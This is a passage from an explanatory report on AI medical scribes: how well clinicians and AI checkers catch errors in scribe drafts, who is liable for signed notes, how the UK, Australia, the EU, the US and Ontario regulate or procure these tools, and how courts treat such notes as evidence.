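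But the physicians in that study were reviewing draft messages to patients, not visit notes. A reviewer who knows what such a message should contain can notice that it lacks an important warning. To notice that a visit note omits a patient's past rash from penicillin, a doctor has to remember the rash or look it up, because medical knowledge alone isn't enough. The study therefore doesn't show that omissions from visit notes are as easy to find as false statements. Fox and colleagues also call the comparison only indicative, because the task and the texts were different.

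The low catch rate is more worrying than the lack of a difference between the two kinds of error. The physicians missed at least two-thirds of the planted errors in each category, even though they were reviewing messages to patients, which are usually shorter than visit notes. They had no source document to check against, so their position was similar to that of a clinician who reviews a draft note without opening the transcript. That clinician, however, has the advantage of having been at the visit.

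### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, quotes a 2025 warning from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care that clinicians are "susceptible to automation bias" when they accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete. Bala, who writes for a medical billing company, argues that the risk grows as the software improves, because doctors would stay alert with a scribe that was wrong half the time but are encouraged to stop checking one that is right 95% of the time.

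Bala's argument that physicians' attention fades is plausible. At the UC Davis rate, a physician sees about 18 drafts without a serious problem for every draft with one, and reading those 18 carefully produces little visible benefit. His evidence is weaker than his argument, though. He cites the 15% of notes that UC Davis physicians signed unedited, but those physicians considered far more than 15% of drafts free of problems.

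Missed errors alone don't demonstrate automation bias. Physicians might miss just as many errors in a colleague's text, in which case the problem would be poor proofreading in general. To test for automation bias, researchers could give clinicians identical drafts containing errors and tell half the clinicians that a person wrote them. Researchers could also follow clinicians for a year to see whether they catch fewer planted errors as they come to trust the software.

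The UC Davis researchers propose a simpler form of monitoring, which is to track how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all. If a physician's editing suddenly drops, the physician might be paying less attention, or an update could have improved the drafts. Someone would have to check a sample of the notes to find out which.

### Errors counted in signed notes

The direct way to test whether clinicians catch errors is to record visits, keep both the draft and the signed note, and check both against the recording by the same criteria. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no study that had done this with signed notes from an AI scribe. The search may have missed one, but the evidence is clearly thin. In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter that was not peer reviewed, Sorin and Klang (2026) call for studies that follow errors from the visit to the draft and on to the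 signed note. They consider review necessary but don't think it can catch every flaw.

Some of the material for such a study already exists. UC Irvine's EHR kept both draft and final text for more than 34,000 visits, which would still need to be compared with what people said. That comparison has to happen before vendors delete the recordings. In the Hawaii pilot, the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. Harvey and colleagues relied on the clinicians' own checks to keep inaccuracies out of the record, but those checks can't reveal the errors that clinicians missed.

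The closest evidence comes from dictation. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) counted errors in the text from the speech recognition program, in the same text after a professional transcriptionist had corrected it, and in the note the physician signed. The table gives results for clinic notes and discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay. Errors in clinical information are those that affect details such as drugs, diagnoses and symptoms.

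| Documents and errors | Speech recognition | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 clinic notes, all errors | 2,513 | 128 | 53 |
| 83 clinic notes, clinical information | 347 | 20 | 9 |
| 75 discharge summaries, all errors | 3,892 | 195 | 163 |
| 75 discharge summaries, clinical information | 578 | 62 | 49 |

Transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors in both kinds of document. Between that stage and the signature, the remaining errors fell by 59% in the clinic notes but by 16% in the discharge summaries. In the summaries, medication errors fell from 14 to 6, while the number of errors stayed at 9 in diagnoses and 14 in physical examinations. These are net changes, so physicians may have corrected more errors than the totals show and introduced a few new ones.

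The physicians had one advantage over users of an AI scribe, because they had composed the text themselves and were checking it against what they had meant to say. But the errors that reached them had already escaped a trained transcriptionist and were probably hard to see. Physicians also removed missing words about as often as extra ones. This does not contradict what Biro and colleagues say about omissions, because a word missing from a dictated sentence often leaves a visible gap, whereas a draft that omits an allergy can still read well.

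The discharge summaries also show that physicians were signing records with uncorrected errors before AI scribes were introduced, so automation bias did not create this problem, though it may make it worse.

O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes were dictated. Where transcriptionists correct dictated text before the clinician reviews it, they may account for most of such an improvement, as they did in the 2018 study. An ambient scribe normally sends its draft straight to the clinician, so the reported reduction may overstate what sign-off alone would achieve.

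### How many serious errors could remain

The share of errors that physicians catch in AI drafts is unknown. At the UC Davis rate of 5.3%, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had a serious problem. About 40 of these would remain in signed notes if physicians caught 90% of them, and about 200 would remain if they caught half.

A physician who signs 20 notes a day would then sign one with a serious error about every nine working days at the higher catch rate and every two days at the lower. Small lapses in both reading drafts and spotting errors are enough to produce the lower rate. A physician who properly reads 95% of drafts and spots 95% of the serious errors in them catches about 90% overall (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). If both figures are 70%, the physician catches about half.

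Both catch rates are illustrative, but they fall within the published range. Fox and colleagues found rates of human error detection from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether the reviewer had the source document. The higher rates came from easier tasks. If reviewers caught 25% of the errors, about 300 serious ones would remain.

The starting figure of 400 is uncertain too. If the true rate is between 3% and 8%, clinicians who caught 90% of the serious errors would miss between 23 and 60, and those who caught 50% would miss between about 110 and 300. The figure of 400 also excludes any serious problems that the physicians overlooked. They reported 23 serious problems in 19 drafts, and seven of these were omissions.

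### Prompt review, checklists and links

The simplest way to catch more errors is to review the draft sooner. If clinicians miss omissions because they forget details of the visit, a doctor who reads the draft before seeing the next patient should find more of them than one who reads it the next day. The software usually produces the draft quickly enough for this, but a clinic that books patients back to back leaves no time for review until the end of the session.

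Kuhn recommends checking drafts against a list of predictable faults, such as statements attributed to the wrong speaker, unsupported content and statements that someone later corrected in the conversation. One draft recorded a thumb splint as applied although the clinician had withdrawn the idea, and checking for corrected statements would have led a clinician to that error. Kuhn also advises clinicians to say important information aloud during the visit, so they have less to remember afterwards. Kuhn did not test whether these recommendations reduce errors.

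The UC Davis survey could serve as a checklist of this kind, since it included direct questions about whether the draft had left anything out or made anything up. Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to complete it, not counting the time to read the draft. That is longer than the 23 seconds per note that Nabla saved physicians in the UCLA trial. A health system could save time by limiting the checklist to medications, allergies and diagnoses, but this would miss errors elsewhere.

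Some scribes link each statement in the draft to the part of the transcript it came from. A doctor who clicked on "Uses a steroid inhaler" would see that the patient had been talking about her sister, and wouldn't have to remember who uses the inhaler. The links don't help the doctor notice omissions, such as a penicillin rash that the patient mentioned but the draft left out, because there is no statement to click on.

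A link from the draft to the transcript is also only as reliable as the transcript. If the speech recognition program replaced one drug name with another, the transcript will appear to confirm the error in the draft. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports frequent errors, such as repeated or missing words, in transcripts from four of six products, and notes that these could make the transcripts harder to consult quickly. A link to the recording would avoid these problems, but listening takes longer than reading.

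### AI checkers

A second AI model can compare the draft with the whole transcript before the clinician sees it, and fatigue and fading memory of the visit don't affect it. In the companion paper to their audit, Fox and colleagues tested how well such checkers work. They built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair included every fact on a list drawn from the consultation, and the other was the same note with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

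The researchers then tried eight versions of a checker based on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The versions differed in whether the model looked for missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured how often each version rated the flawed note below its correct counterpart, counting a tie as half, so random guessing would score 0.5.

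The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, and a score of 0.50 is no better than chance. Two of the versions, run on a Google model, showed the same gap.

The explanation resembles the one that Biro and colleagues give for clinicians. If a note says that the patient uses a steroid inhaler, the model can search the transcript for support. But if the note leaves out the penicillin rash, asking the model "Is anything missing?" doesn't tell it what to look for. Some checkers aren't instructed to look for omissions at all. The one that Composo, the researchers' company, uses in its own evaluation work was instructed that omissions are not errors.

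The researchers' method replaces one vague question with many specific ones by listing the facts first. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation. A second step removes poorly supported facts and grades the rest by importance. The model then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system alerts the clinician if a critical one is missing. For the patient with the cough, one question would be "Does the note record the penicillin rash?", which the model can answer by searching the note.

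The list alone produced about a third of the improvement, and giving a separate verdict on each fact produced the rest. When the researchers averaged the verdicts into one score, complete notes and notes with an omission had similar scores (95.3% and 92.9% of the listed facts), because one missing fact among nearly 40 hardly changes the average.

They also tested a version that is cheaper to run, in which a single prompt tells the model to list the facts and then check them, with enough computing time for both. In practice, a checker has only one note and no correct version to compare it with, so its usefulness depends on how often it flags notes with missing facts and how often it wrongly flags complete notes.

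| Checker | Alarm when a fact was missing | Alarm when the note was complete |
|---|---|---|
| One general question, scored, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| One general question, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Facts listed first, each checked separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Facts listed and checked in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both list-first methods are clearly better than the general questions, but each misses more than 60% of the notes with an omission. They do better with critical omissions, of which the separate checks catch 39.7% and the single prompt catches 58.9%. The separate checks cost about 45 cents a note, compared with about 5 cents for the single prompt, but they name the missing fact, so the clinician can go straight to it. The single prompt, as tested, returned only a score.

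Both methods usually miss an omission when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note, such as a penicillin rash that is in the history but not in the allergy list. Of the benchmark's 57 omissions of this kind, the separate checks caught none and the single prompt caught four.

Results on actual scribe drafts were less encouraging. The researchers ran both methods on 261 drafts from their audit, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of those, but also 44.2% of the drafts in which the audit had confirmed no error of any kind. At that rate, a clinician with 20 error-free drafts a day would get about nine false alarms. Some of the flags on those drafts in the study may have been justified, because the audit's skeptical reviewers dismissed many arguable omissions. After the researchers made the single prompt less sensitive, it flagged 32.2% of the drafts with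 omissions and 5.2% of the others.

A checker that misses most omissions can also give false reassurance. If 18% of drafts have an omission, as at UC Davis, and the single prompt works as well as it did on the benchmark, about 13% of the drafts it doesn't flag would still have an omission. A clinician who skipped the review because nothing was flagged would be showing automation bias toward the checker instead of the scribe.

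The benchmark measures what the software detects, not whether clinicians who receive its alerts sign more accurate notes. The method might also help clinicians without software. A doctor could jot down the few most important facts before opening the draft, then check the draft for each one. That would take a few seconds, and the list could include the wheeze, which is missing from the transcript.

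## Who answers for a signed note, and who checks the software

Clinicians miss some errors in AI drafts, and someone then has to answer for them. Suppose the doctor in the invented visit signs the draft without noticing that it leaves out the penicillin rash. Months later a colleague reads the note, sees no allergy listed and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The patient could complain that the note was wrong, that the prescription injured her, or that the software recorded her remark about the rash but left it out of the draft.

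By signing the note, the doctor accepted it as accurate and is therefore responsible for the omission, whether or not the software caused it. Responsibility for the injury depends on more than the signature. Broadly, a patient who claims negligence has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell short of a reasonable standard and harmed her as a result. The doctor who signed may have been negligent, but so may the colleague, who could have asked about allergies before prescribing. The signature also doesn't show whether the vendor designed the software well or the clinic chose it carefully.

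Official guidance on scribes usually states that the clinician remains responsible for checking the output. This responsibility concerns the accuracy of the note, but readers can easily think it also answers the other two complaints.

### What the signer takes on

Medicare's signature rules already require clinicians to verify notes written by human scribes, even if a note carries only the clinician's name. An AI scribe fits the same arrangement. Silence does not count as authentication, so a hospital could not finalize a draft just because the clinician had not objected within a day.

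British authorities describe the duty in similar terms. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2026), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, states that clinicians must review and verify transcripts, summaries and other outputs before anyone uses them in patient care. NHS England, which runs the National Health Service in England, told hospital boards in a joint letter with the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that users must review, validate and approve whatever a scribe generates.

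In August 2024, the agency that registers health practitioners in Australia published guidance. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, practitioners must apply human judgment to AI outputs and understand a tool's training, intended use and limitations. Under a separate government guide, the clinician is responsible for confirming that records are accurate and complete. Completeness is harder to confirm. Another Australian legal article, Mondaq's *Transforming Healthcare*, advises doctors to check the note while the consultation is still fresh in their minds.

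The requirement to understand the tool is also hard to meet. Training can teach a doctor that scribes sometimes omit things, but not how often a particular product omits an allergy, because these products rarely undergo independent testing. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates objected to the MHRA's position partly because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

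Courts have so far given little guidance on how these duties apply in a dispute about a scribe. *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the British law firm Ashfords, describes the case law on liability for such products as scarce. A judge would probably ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error, which is open to argument, especially when the error is an omission.

### The employer and the vendor

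The doctor who signs a note often has no say in the decisions that affect how many errors the draft contains. A hospital or group practice usually picks the product and the note templates, decides whether to connect the scribe to the EHR, and sets the appointment schedule that determines how soon after a visit the doctor can read the draft.

NHS England warns in *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* that NHS organizations may be liable for claims arising from AI products, particularly where there is a non-delegable duty of care. An organization with such a duty can give the work to another person or company but still answers to the patient if they do it badly. Ashfords similarly expects that a supplier may not be fully responsible even where a claimant can identify it, and that the duty may then fall on the NHS trust (the public body that runs a group of hospitals)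 or another care provider.

In England, the organization must also appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, write a safety case (a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough for the organization to use) and monitor the scribe once it is running. NHS England advises organizations to audit their clinical documentation and to collect this monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A trust that never sampled its scribe's notes would have failed to monitor it properly, even if every doctor read every draft. Lawyers in Australia see a comparable risk for clinics. *Transforming Healthcare* lists inadequate training of employed doctors and failure to keep the software updated among the medico-legal problems that scribes may cause.

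The supplier controls the microphone settings, the speech recognition, the language model and the instructions on what the model should leave out. A doctor may learn over several months that a scribe tends to omit allergies mentioned late in a visit, and then an update can change how the scribe performs without the doctor knowing. In their letter, NHS England and the MHRA therefore ask boards to secure contractual rights to audit the supplier, deal with poor performance and manage changes to the product's functions, including when the supplier updates the AI model. According to the guidance for NHS organizations, a clear contract on each side's roles and liability can also reduce the organizations' financial exposure.

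A contract can also shift responsibility to the customer. If it requires the customer to have a clinician review every draft, the vendor can argue that an error in a signed note is the customer's breach. A national health service has some power to resist such a term, but a doctor in a small practice will usually accept the standard one or do without the product. The contract mainly determines whether the vendor or the buyer bears the cost of an error. Injured patients are not parties to it, and neither are most of the doctors who sign the notes.

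### Whether the signer should carry it alone

The doctor is the obvious person to hold responsible because the doctor saw the patient. If the doctor heard a wheeze and did not mention it aloud, neither the vendor nor the hospital can know. A vendor that had to pay for every wrong note would be paying for some omissions that no software could have caught from a sound recording. Doctors also had a professional duty to keep accurate records before scribes arrived, and they accept it in return for considerable freedom in how they write.

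Having one named person responsible also helps others who use the note. The next doctor knows whom to call about an odd entry, and the patient knows where to send a request for a correction. If responsibility were spread over a doctor, a hospital and a software company, each could blame the other two. A doctor who would face no consequences for a wrong note also has less reason to put the roughly 23 seconds saved by a scribe into reading the draft properly.

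However, the doctor can't inspect the model or refuse an update, and may not have time to read slowly if the clinic has filled the schedule. Reviewers also miss many errors, including most of those planted in the experiment with messages to patients. Making the signer responsible for every error may be a reasonable way to settle whose note it is, but it can't make people notice errors they usually overlook.

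Holding the doctor responsible may not compensate the patient. Since negligence depends on reasonable care, a doctor could defend signing a note that left out the rash by showing that most careful doctors would have missed the omission too. The patient would then have to claim against the clinic or the vendor. If both successfully argue that the doctor's review was the safeguard, she may have nobody to claim from for her injury. There is so little case law that it is hard to say how likely this is.

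Making the signer solely responsible for errors also gives vendors less reason to fix them in the software. A vendor that stops its model from omitting allergies improves every customer's drafts, whereas each doctor can correct only their own. Competition should still push vendors to fix errors if buyers can tell which product makes fewer, but buyers mostly can't, because published error rates depend so heavily on the standard used to review the notes.

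It seems more sensible to ask who could reasonably have prevented a particular error. The doctor could have prevented the omission of the unspoken wheeze by saying it aloud or typing it in. Preventing "Denies smoking" and the missing rash was mainly up to the vendor, assuming the transcript was correct. If the doctor had to review 20 drafts at the end of the day because the clinic left no gaps between patients, the clinic is partly responsible for whatever the doctor forgot. But once the vendor has deleted the recording and transcript, nobody can prove at which step the patient's remark was lost, or that she made it at all.

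The proposals for sharing responsibility differ mainly in who would enforce them. NHS England relies on contracts between the buyer and the supplier. The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital physicians, wants medical device law to cover all scribes so that the manufacturer shares the responsibility, and wants systems to detect harm once the tools are in use (*RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*). Digital Rights Watch, an Australian advocacy group, wants mandatory tests for accuracy and bias. It proposes that the government's AI Safety Institute test the models independently, according to Information Age's *Patients deserve right to refuse AI scribes, watchdog warns*.

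### When a scribe counts as a medical device

Medical device law puts duties on the manufacturer before any doctor sees a draft. Whether it covers a scribe depends on the country and, to a large degree, on what the manufacturer claims about the product.

On July 29, 2026, the MHRA published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, its guidance for Great Britain. Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the MHRA infers from the instructions, labels and advertising as well as from what the software does. Software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat disease is a medical device, but software that documents a conversation is not, even though doctors may later use the document to make a diagnosis. The table gives six of the MHRA's nine examples.

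| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarizes the visit for the clinician to review | No |
| Proposes entries for the medication list, for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Only summarizes the visit, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers optional "insights" with possible diagnoses, under a disclaimer | Yes |
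| Saves the record and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

Clinician review helps separate non-device software from device software in this scheme. The agency describes each non-device example as producing something for a clinician to check, while one of the device examples finalizes the record with no check. A vendor therefore has a regulatory reason, as well as a legal one, to insist that the doctor review everything. The scheme doesn't depend on evidence that the review finds the errors.

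The Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes are "inference machines", because they select what is important enough to include. It also objects that similar products may face different rules depending on their marketing. The agency's examples support the second point, since two products have identical functions but only one counts as a medical device. This follows from the UK's device regulations, which define a product by its intended purpose, so the agency could not have ignored that purpose. The rule also has some use, because a company that wants to advertise better diagnoses has to accept regulation.

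Cases are harder when a scribe does more than its maker intended. In the invented draft, the software turned "this could be asthma" into "Asthma". If the maker had designed it to suggest diagnoses, it would be a device. The MHRA accepts that generative products sometimes produce unintended or hallucinated content and does not treat this, by itself, as a new intended purpose. It expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design first and to use warnings last, since warnings are the weakest protection. An instruction to check every draft is close to a warning. But the guidance does not cover the safe use of non-device products, so this order of priorities applies much less strongly to an ordinary scribe.

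Until then, England had stricter requirements. According to a summary by SSLMCs, which represents general practitioners, NHS England issued a notice in June 2025 requiring at least Class I device status for any scribe that summarizes consultations. The notice placed liability for using a non-compliant product on the organization or the individual clinician. An October 2025 notice on the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service website set the same condition for suppliers to join a national registry. The MHRA says its guidance does not change the law, and the Royal College calls it a departure from previous NHS guidance. Both are right, because the law stayed the same but the NHS stopped requiring Class I status for products that only transcribe and summarize.

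The practical loss is smaller than it may seem. Class I is the lowest risk class, and the UK rules require an outside body to certify a device only from Class IIa upward. A Class I scribe normally reached the market on its manufacturer's own declaration, though that declaration did bring the manufacturer under device law and its safety requirements. The Royal College is concerned that, without it, responsibility for a harmful omission will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. The agency answers that clinicians still have the same duty to verify outputs. That is true, but it doesn't address the college's objection, which is about who else has a duty.

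Other checks remain in England. Suppliers must complete a clinical safety assessment, and those on the registry must also give evidence of benefit in the NHS setting they propose to serve and explain how they monitor performance. Suppliers must also meet these requirements during pilots, which can run for up to four months. But the registry is self-certified. NHS England checks that the supplier has completed the submission and does not endorse any product, so the buyer has to judge the quality of the evidence. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the MHRA's clarity.

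Australia's regulator applies a fairly similar test, although it sounds much stricter. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) identified around 100 suppliers of scribes, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and then examined the 12 most widely used products. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle*, eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. Most of the companies had started with transcription and then added features that suggest diagnoses, treatments or investigations. A British company that added the same features would also come under device law.

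The Australian threshold may still be somewhat lower, because it also covers software that generates clinical conclusions or assessments. Most scribes write an assessment section. A scribe that writes "probable asthma" because the doctor said it aloud is only recording a conclusion, but the same scribe has arguably generated one if it worked out the diagnosis from the symptoms.

Scribes that count as devices must be on the Australian register unless they are exempt, and the TGA can take action against suppliers that ignore this. An exempt product must still show the clinician how it arrived at a recommendation, and it may not analyze information from another device. In The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, an official says the regulator is moving to enforcement after 12 months of discussions, and some action could follow within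 the next 12 months. She also reports a lack of controls for monitoring foreseeable risks once the products are in use. This is a problem for plain scribes as much as for those that give advice.

The European Union has not settled whether AI scribes are medical devices. Some assessments have concluded that a scribe is not a device if it writes a first draft for a doctor to review, according to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), but opinion seems to be moving toward treating scribes generally as devices, and perhaps as ones that need assessment by an outside body. If they do need outside assessment, they would also be high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act and subject to most of its main duties. A company could then sell the same scribe as office software in the UK and as a high-risk AI system in the EU.

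In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of health software out of the definition of a medical device, including administrative software and, under certain conditions, electronic patient records. A scribe that only drafts notes seems to fit best in this exempt group. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment has to meet stricter conditions to stay outside the definition, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The federal health IT office, which sets certification rules for EHR software, has also proposed dropping requirements for usability testing and AI transparency. Usability tests can show whether clinicians notice an error on the screen where they sign, and transparency rules can let a hospital see how a company tested its AI, so without these requirements hospitals would have to do more of the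 checking themselves.

### How Ontario approved 20 scribes

Ontario's government checked AI scribes through purchasing instead of device law. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, invited bids and approved a list of 20 vendors. Doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and others could buy from the list but were free to buy a scribe that was not on it. The Auditor General of Ontario examined the process in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

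Vendors first declared that they met certain requirements, including that their software generated comprehensive notes. Those that did moved on to a scored stage. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and the vendors ran their software on them and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from Ontario Health and OntarioMD, which supports doctors in using digital tools, then judged whether each note was an accurate and complete summary.

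The scribes from all 20 approved vendors produced notes with at least one kind of inaccuracy. Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Evaluators also found notes that included "no masses found" or described the patient as anxious, although nobody discussed either in the recordings. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patients' mental health problems in at least one of the two visits, and six missed some or all of these details in both.

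These figures count products with an error in at least one of two notes, so they look worse than an error rate per note would. A scribe that was wrong once counts the same as one that was wrong twice. The mental health figures allow a rough conversion to a rate per note. If the six scribes that failed both tests are among the 17, the other 11 failed one, so details were missing from 23 of the 40 notes, or 58%. That is still a lot, but it comes from only two conversations. Every vendor had the same recordings, so one badly pronounced name could account for all 12 wrong drugs. No doctor wrote notes from these recordings for comparison. The evaluators also saw only drafts, so the results can't show which errors would have remained after a doctor's review.

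The test may also have made the products look better than they were. Vendors worked offline, without a live demonstration, and simply attested that they had not edited the notes. The auditor points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. On the other hand, the tested software is old by the standards of this field, since the testing took place before Ontario recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024 (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The findings are therefore better evidence of how the province chose its scribes than of how those products perform now.

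In the scoring, accuracy counted for little. The table shows some of the criteria, with the average score of the approved vendors.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| All criteria, including others | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy made up just under 4% of the total score. Supply Ontario gave eight times as much weight to a vendor's local presence, and more than twice as much to accepting the province's contract without asking for changes. No criterion had a minimum score. Vendors needed 371 points in total to pass. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, and would still have passed without those 12 points.

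The agency relied on vendors' word for much of the rest. Eleven approved vendors supplied no outside audit report or security certification, and five did not submit the required assessments of privacy and security threats. Vendors had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to provide test results. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, physicians who use scribes argue that this reliance on vendors' own statements was a more important finding than the fabrications that made headlines. They have a point, because buyers can expect some errors from any scribe, but a process that hardly counts errors can't steer doctors toward the products that make fewer.

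Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias, privacy and security more weight. It argued that the mandatory and scored criteria together already weighted them appropriately, though vendors vouched for their own compliance in the mandatory stage. It agreed to set minimum scores in future. Minimum scores are probably more useful than extra weight, because they stop a vendor from making up for bad notes with points from elsewhere, which is possible even when a criterion is heavily weighted. The agency also agreed to require results of bias tests, but promised only to consider live demonstrations.

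Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, stressed that the errors had occurred in testing and not in use with patients. They did occur in testing, but the province ran the tests to decide which products doctors should use, and then approved the ones that had made the errors. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, replied that about 5,000 Ontario doctors were using scribes, and said she had asked her own physician to look over the transcript after her visit.

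Officials also pointed to the requirement that doctors review the notes and said they had no reports of patient harm, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The lack of reports is only weak reassurance. A clinician who gives a patient poor care because a note left out a suicide attempt will not usually know that the patient had mentioned it or that the scribe omitted it, so the province would rarely receive a report connecting the harm to the software.

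OntarioMD had issued guidelines on manual review, but the approved scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had done it. The auditor cited England as a better example because the NHS told its organizations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Eleven weeks after the auditor's report was published, the MHRA confirmed that products that only transcribe and summarize are not medical devices.

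The auditor recommended a software control that makes users attest that they have reviewed the note. Supply Ontario agreed to ask vendors whether this is feasible for future purchases. The auditor's office follows up on its recommendations after two and five years, and the government has stated that it already acted on some of them, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). An attestation could remind a hurried doctor to go back and read the draft. It could also become one more click before the signature, leaving the same errors in the note and making them harder for the doctor to explain. A prompt to confirm each drug and allergy would be more likely to change what the doctor reads, though it would use up some of the time the scribe had saved.

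## The signed note as evidence of what happened

Responsibility for an error depends on what happened in the visit, and the people who were there may disagree about it. The patient with the cough may insist that she mentioned her penicillin rash, while the doctor, who signed a note that omits it, doesn't remember her mentioning it. The signed note will often be the only account from that day. Courts have long accepted medical notes as evidence, but their reasons depend on the text coming from someone who knew what had happened.

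### Why courts accept medical notes

Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that one side offers to prove that the statement is true. US courts normally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine a document. "Cough for three weeks" is hearsay if a lawyer uses the note to prove how long the patient had been coughing.

Business records are an exception to the hearsay rule. According to vLex's *§ 33.10 Business Records*, the exception grew out of the "shop book" rule for merchants' accounts, and it exists partly because people who keep records as part of their job have a duty to make them accurate. Doctors have that duty too, and they also need an accurate note for the patient's next visit.

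The federal version is Rule 803(6), whose text appears in Open Casebook's *803(6) and 902(10)* and *Rule 803*. It covers records of events, conditions, opinions and diagnoses, under five conditions:

1. Someone with knowledge made the record at or near the time, or supplied the information for it.
2. The organization kept the record in the course of its regular activity.
3. Making such records was a regular practice.
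4. A records custodian or another qualified witness confirms all this, in testimony or in writing.
5. The opposing side does not show that the source of the information, or the method or circumstances of preparation, make the record untrustworthy.

A note that meets these conditions is admissible, but the judge or jury can still disbelieve it. The exception matters more to the clinic than to the patient. In an example from Indiana University teaching notes, a landlord needs the exception to use a record of property damage against a tenant, but the tenant can use it against the landlord as an admission. By the same logic, a patient can usually use a clinic's note against it without the exception.

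A missing entry can also be evidence. Rule 803(7) lets a party use it to prove that something did not happen, if the organization regularly recorded matters of that kind. The doctor could argue that the patient never mentioned the rash, because the clinic records allergies and this note lists none.

Malpractice suits usually go to state courts, which have their own rules of evidence. North Carolina's are similar to the federal ones. Its provision on missing entries, in the North Carolina General Assembly's *G.S. 8C-1, Rule 803*, applies to matters that the organization regularly recorded and preserved, unless the sources of information or other circumstances indicate a lack of trustworthiness. The federal rule requires the opposing side to show that lack of trustworthiness, while North Carolina's does not specify which side must show it.

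Even before AI scribes, a missing entry was weak evidence that something had not been discussed. *Beyond human ears* cites a pilot study of home nursing in which about half of the patient problems that nurses and patients discussed never reached the EHR. AI scribes may record more of what people say, but they also leave things out.

### Applying the conditions to an AI-drafted note

An AI-drafted note easily meets the conditions about regular practice. Clinics produce a note for every visit whatever software they use, and the Indiana teaching notes treat computer records like any other business record. A custodian can explain how the EHR stores notes and signatures, but probably not why a language model wrote a particular sentence. The rule doesn't seem to require that second explanation.

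Timing is slightly less clear. The draft appears almost at once, but the doctor may not review and sign it until the next day, as sometimes happened at UC Davis. If the doctor "makes" the record by signing it, the opposing side could argue that a day is too long. A court would probably accept the delay, since doctors who type or dictate also finish notes the next day.

The knowledge requirement is harder to meet. A language model isn't "someone with knowledge", but the rule also accepts a record made from information that such a person transmitted. That covers a typist working from dictation and arguably software working from a conversation. The doctor who signs the note was also in the room and accepts the text as accurate.

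But this reasoning fails for a fabricated line. If the AI made up "Denies smoking", nobody transmitted that information, so the only knowledge behind the line is whatever the doctor applied when reviewing the draft. A reader of the signed note can't tell which lines were fabricated. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, raises the question of how to distinguish a physician's observations from AI-generated text.

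The patient's lawyer would probably try to keep the note out by arguing that it is untrustworthy. Published error rates would be of limited help, because they don't show that a particular signed sentence is wrong. Evidence that the doctor signed a long draft four seconds after opening it, or that another sentence in the note is false, would be more persuasive. The clinic could reply that the doctor had a duty to verify the text and that handwritten and dictated notes contain errors too. The federal rule requires the patient's side to show that the note is untrustworthy, but the clinic and the vendor control the evidence of how the software prepared it, and may have deleted that evidence.

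Doctors who have forgotten a visit by the time of a trial may also be able to read their note aloud in place of the lost memory. Rule 803(5), which Indiana University's *Rule 803* reproduces, allows this if the witness "made or adopted" the record while the matter was fresh and the record accurately reflects what the witness knew. A doctor who reads and signs an AI draft adopts it, but one who signed without reading would have difficulty testifying that the text reflected his or her knowledge.

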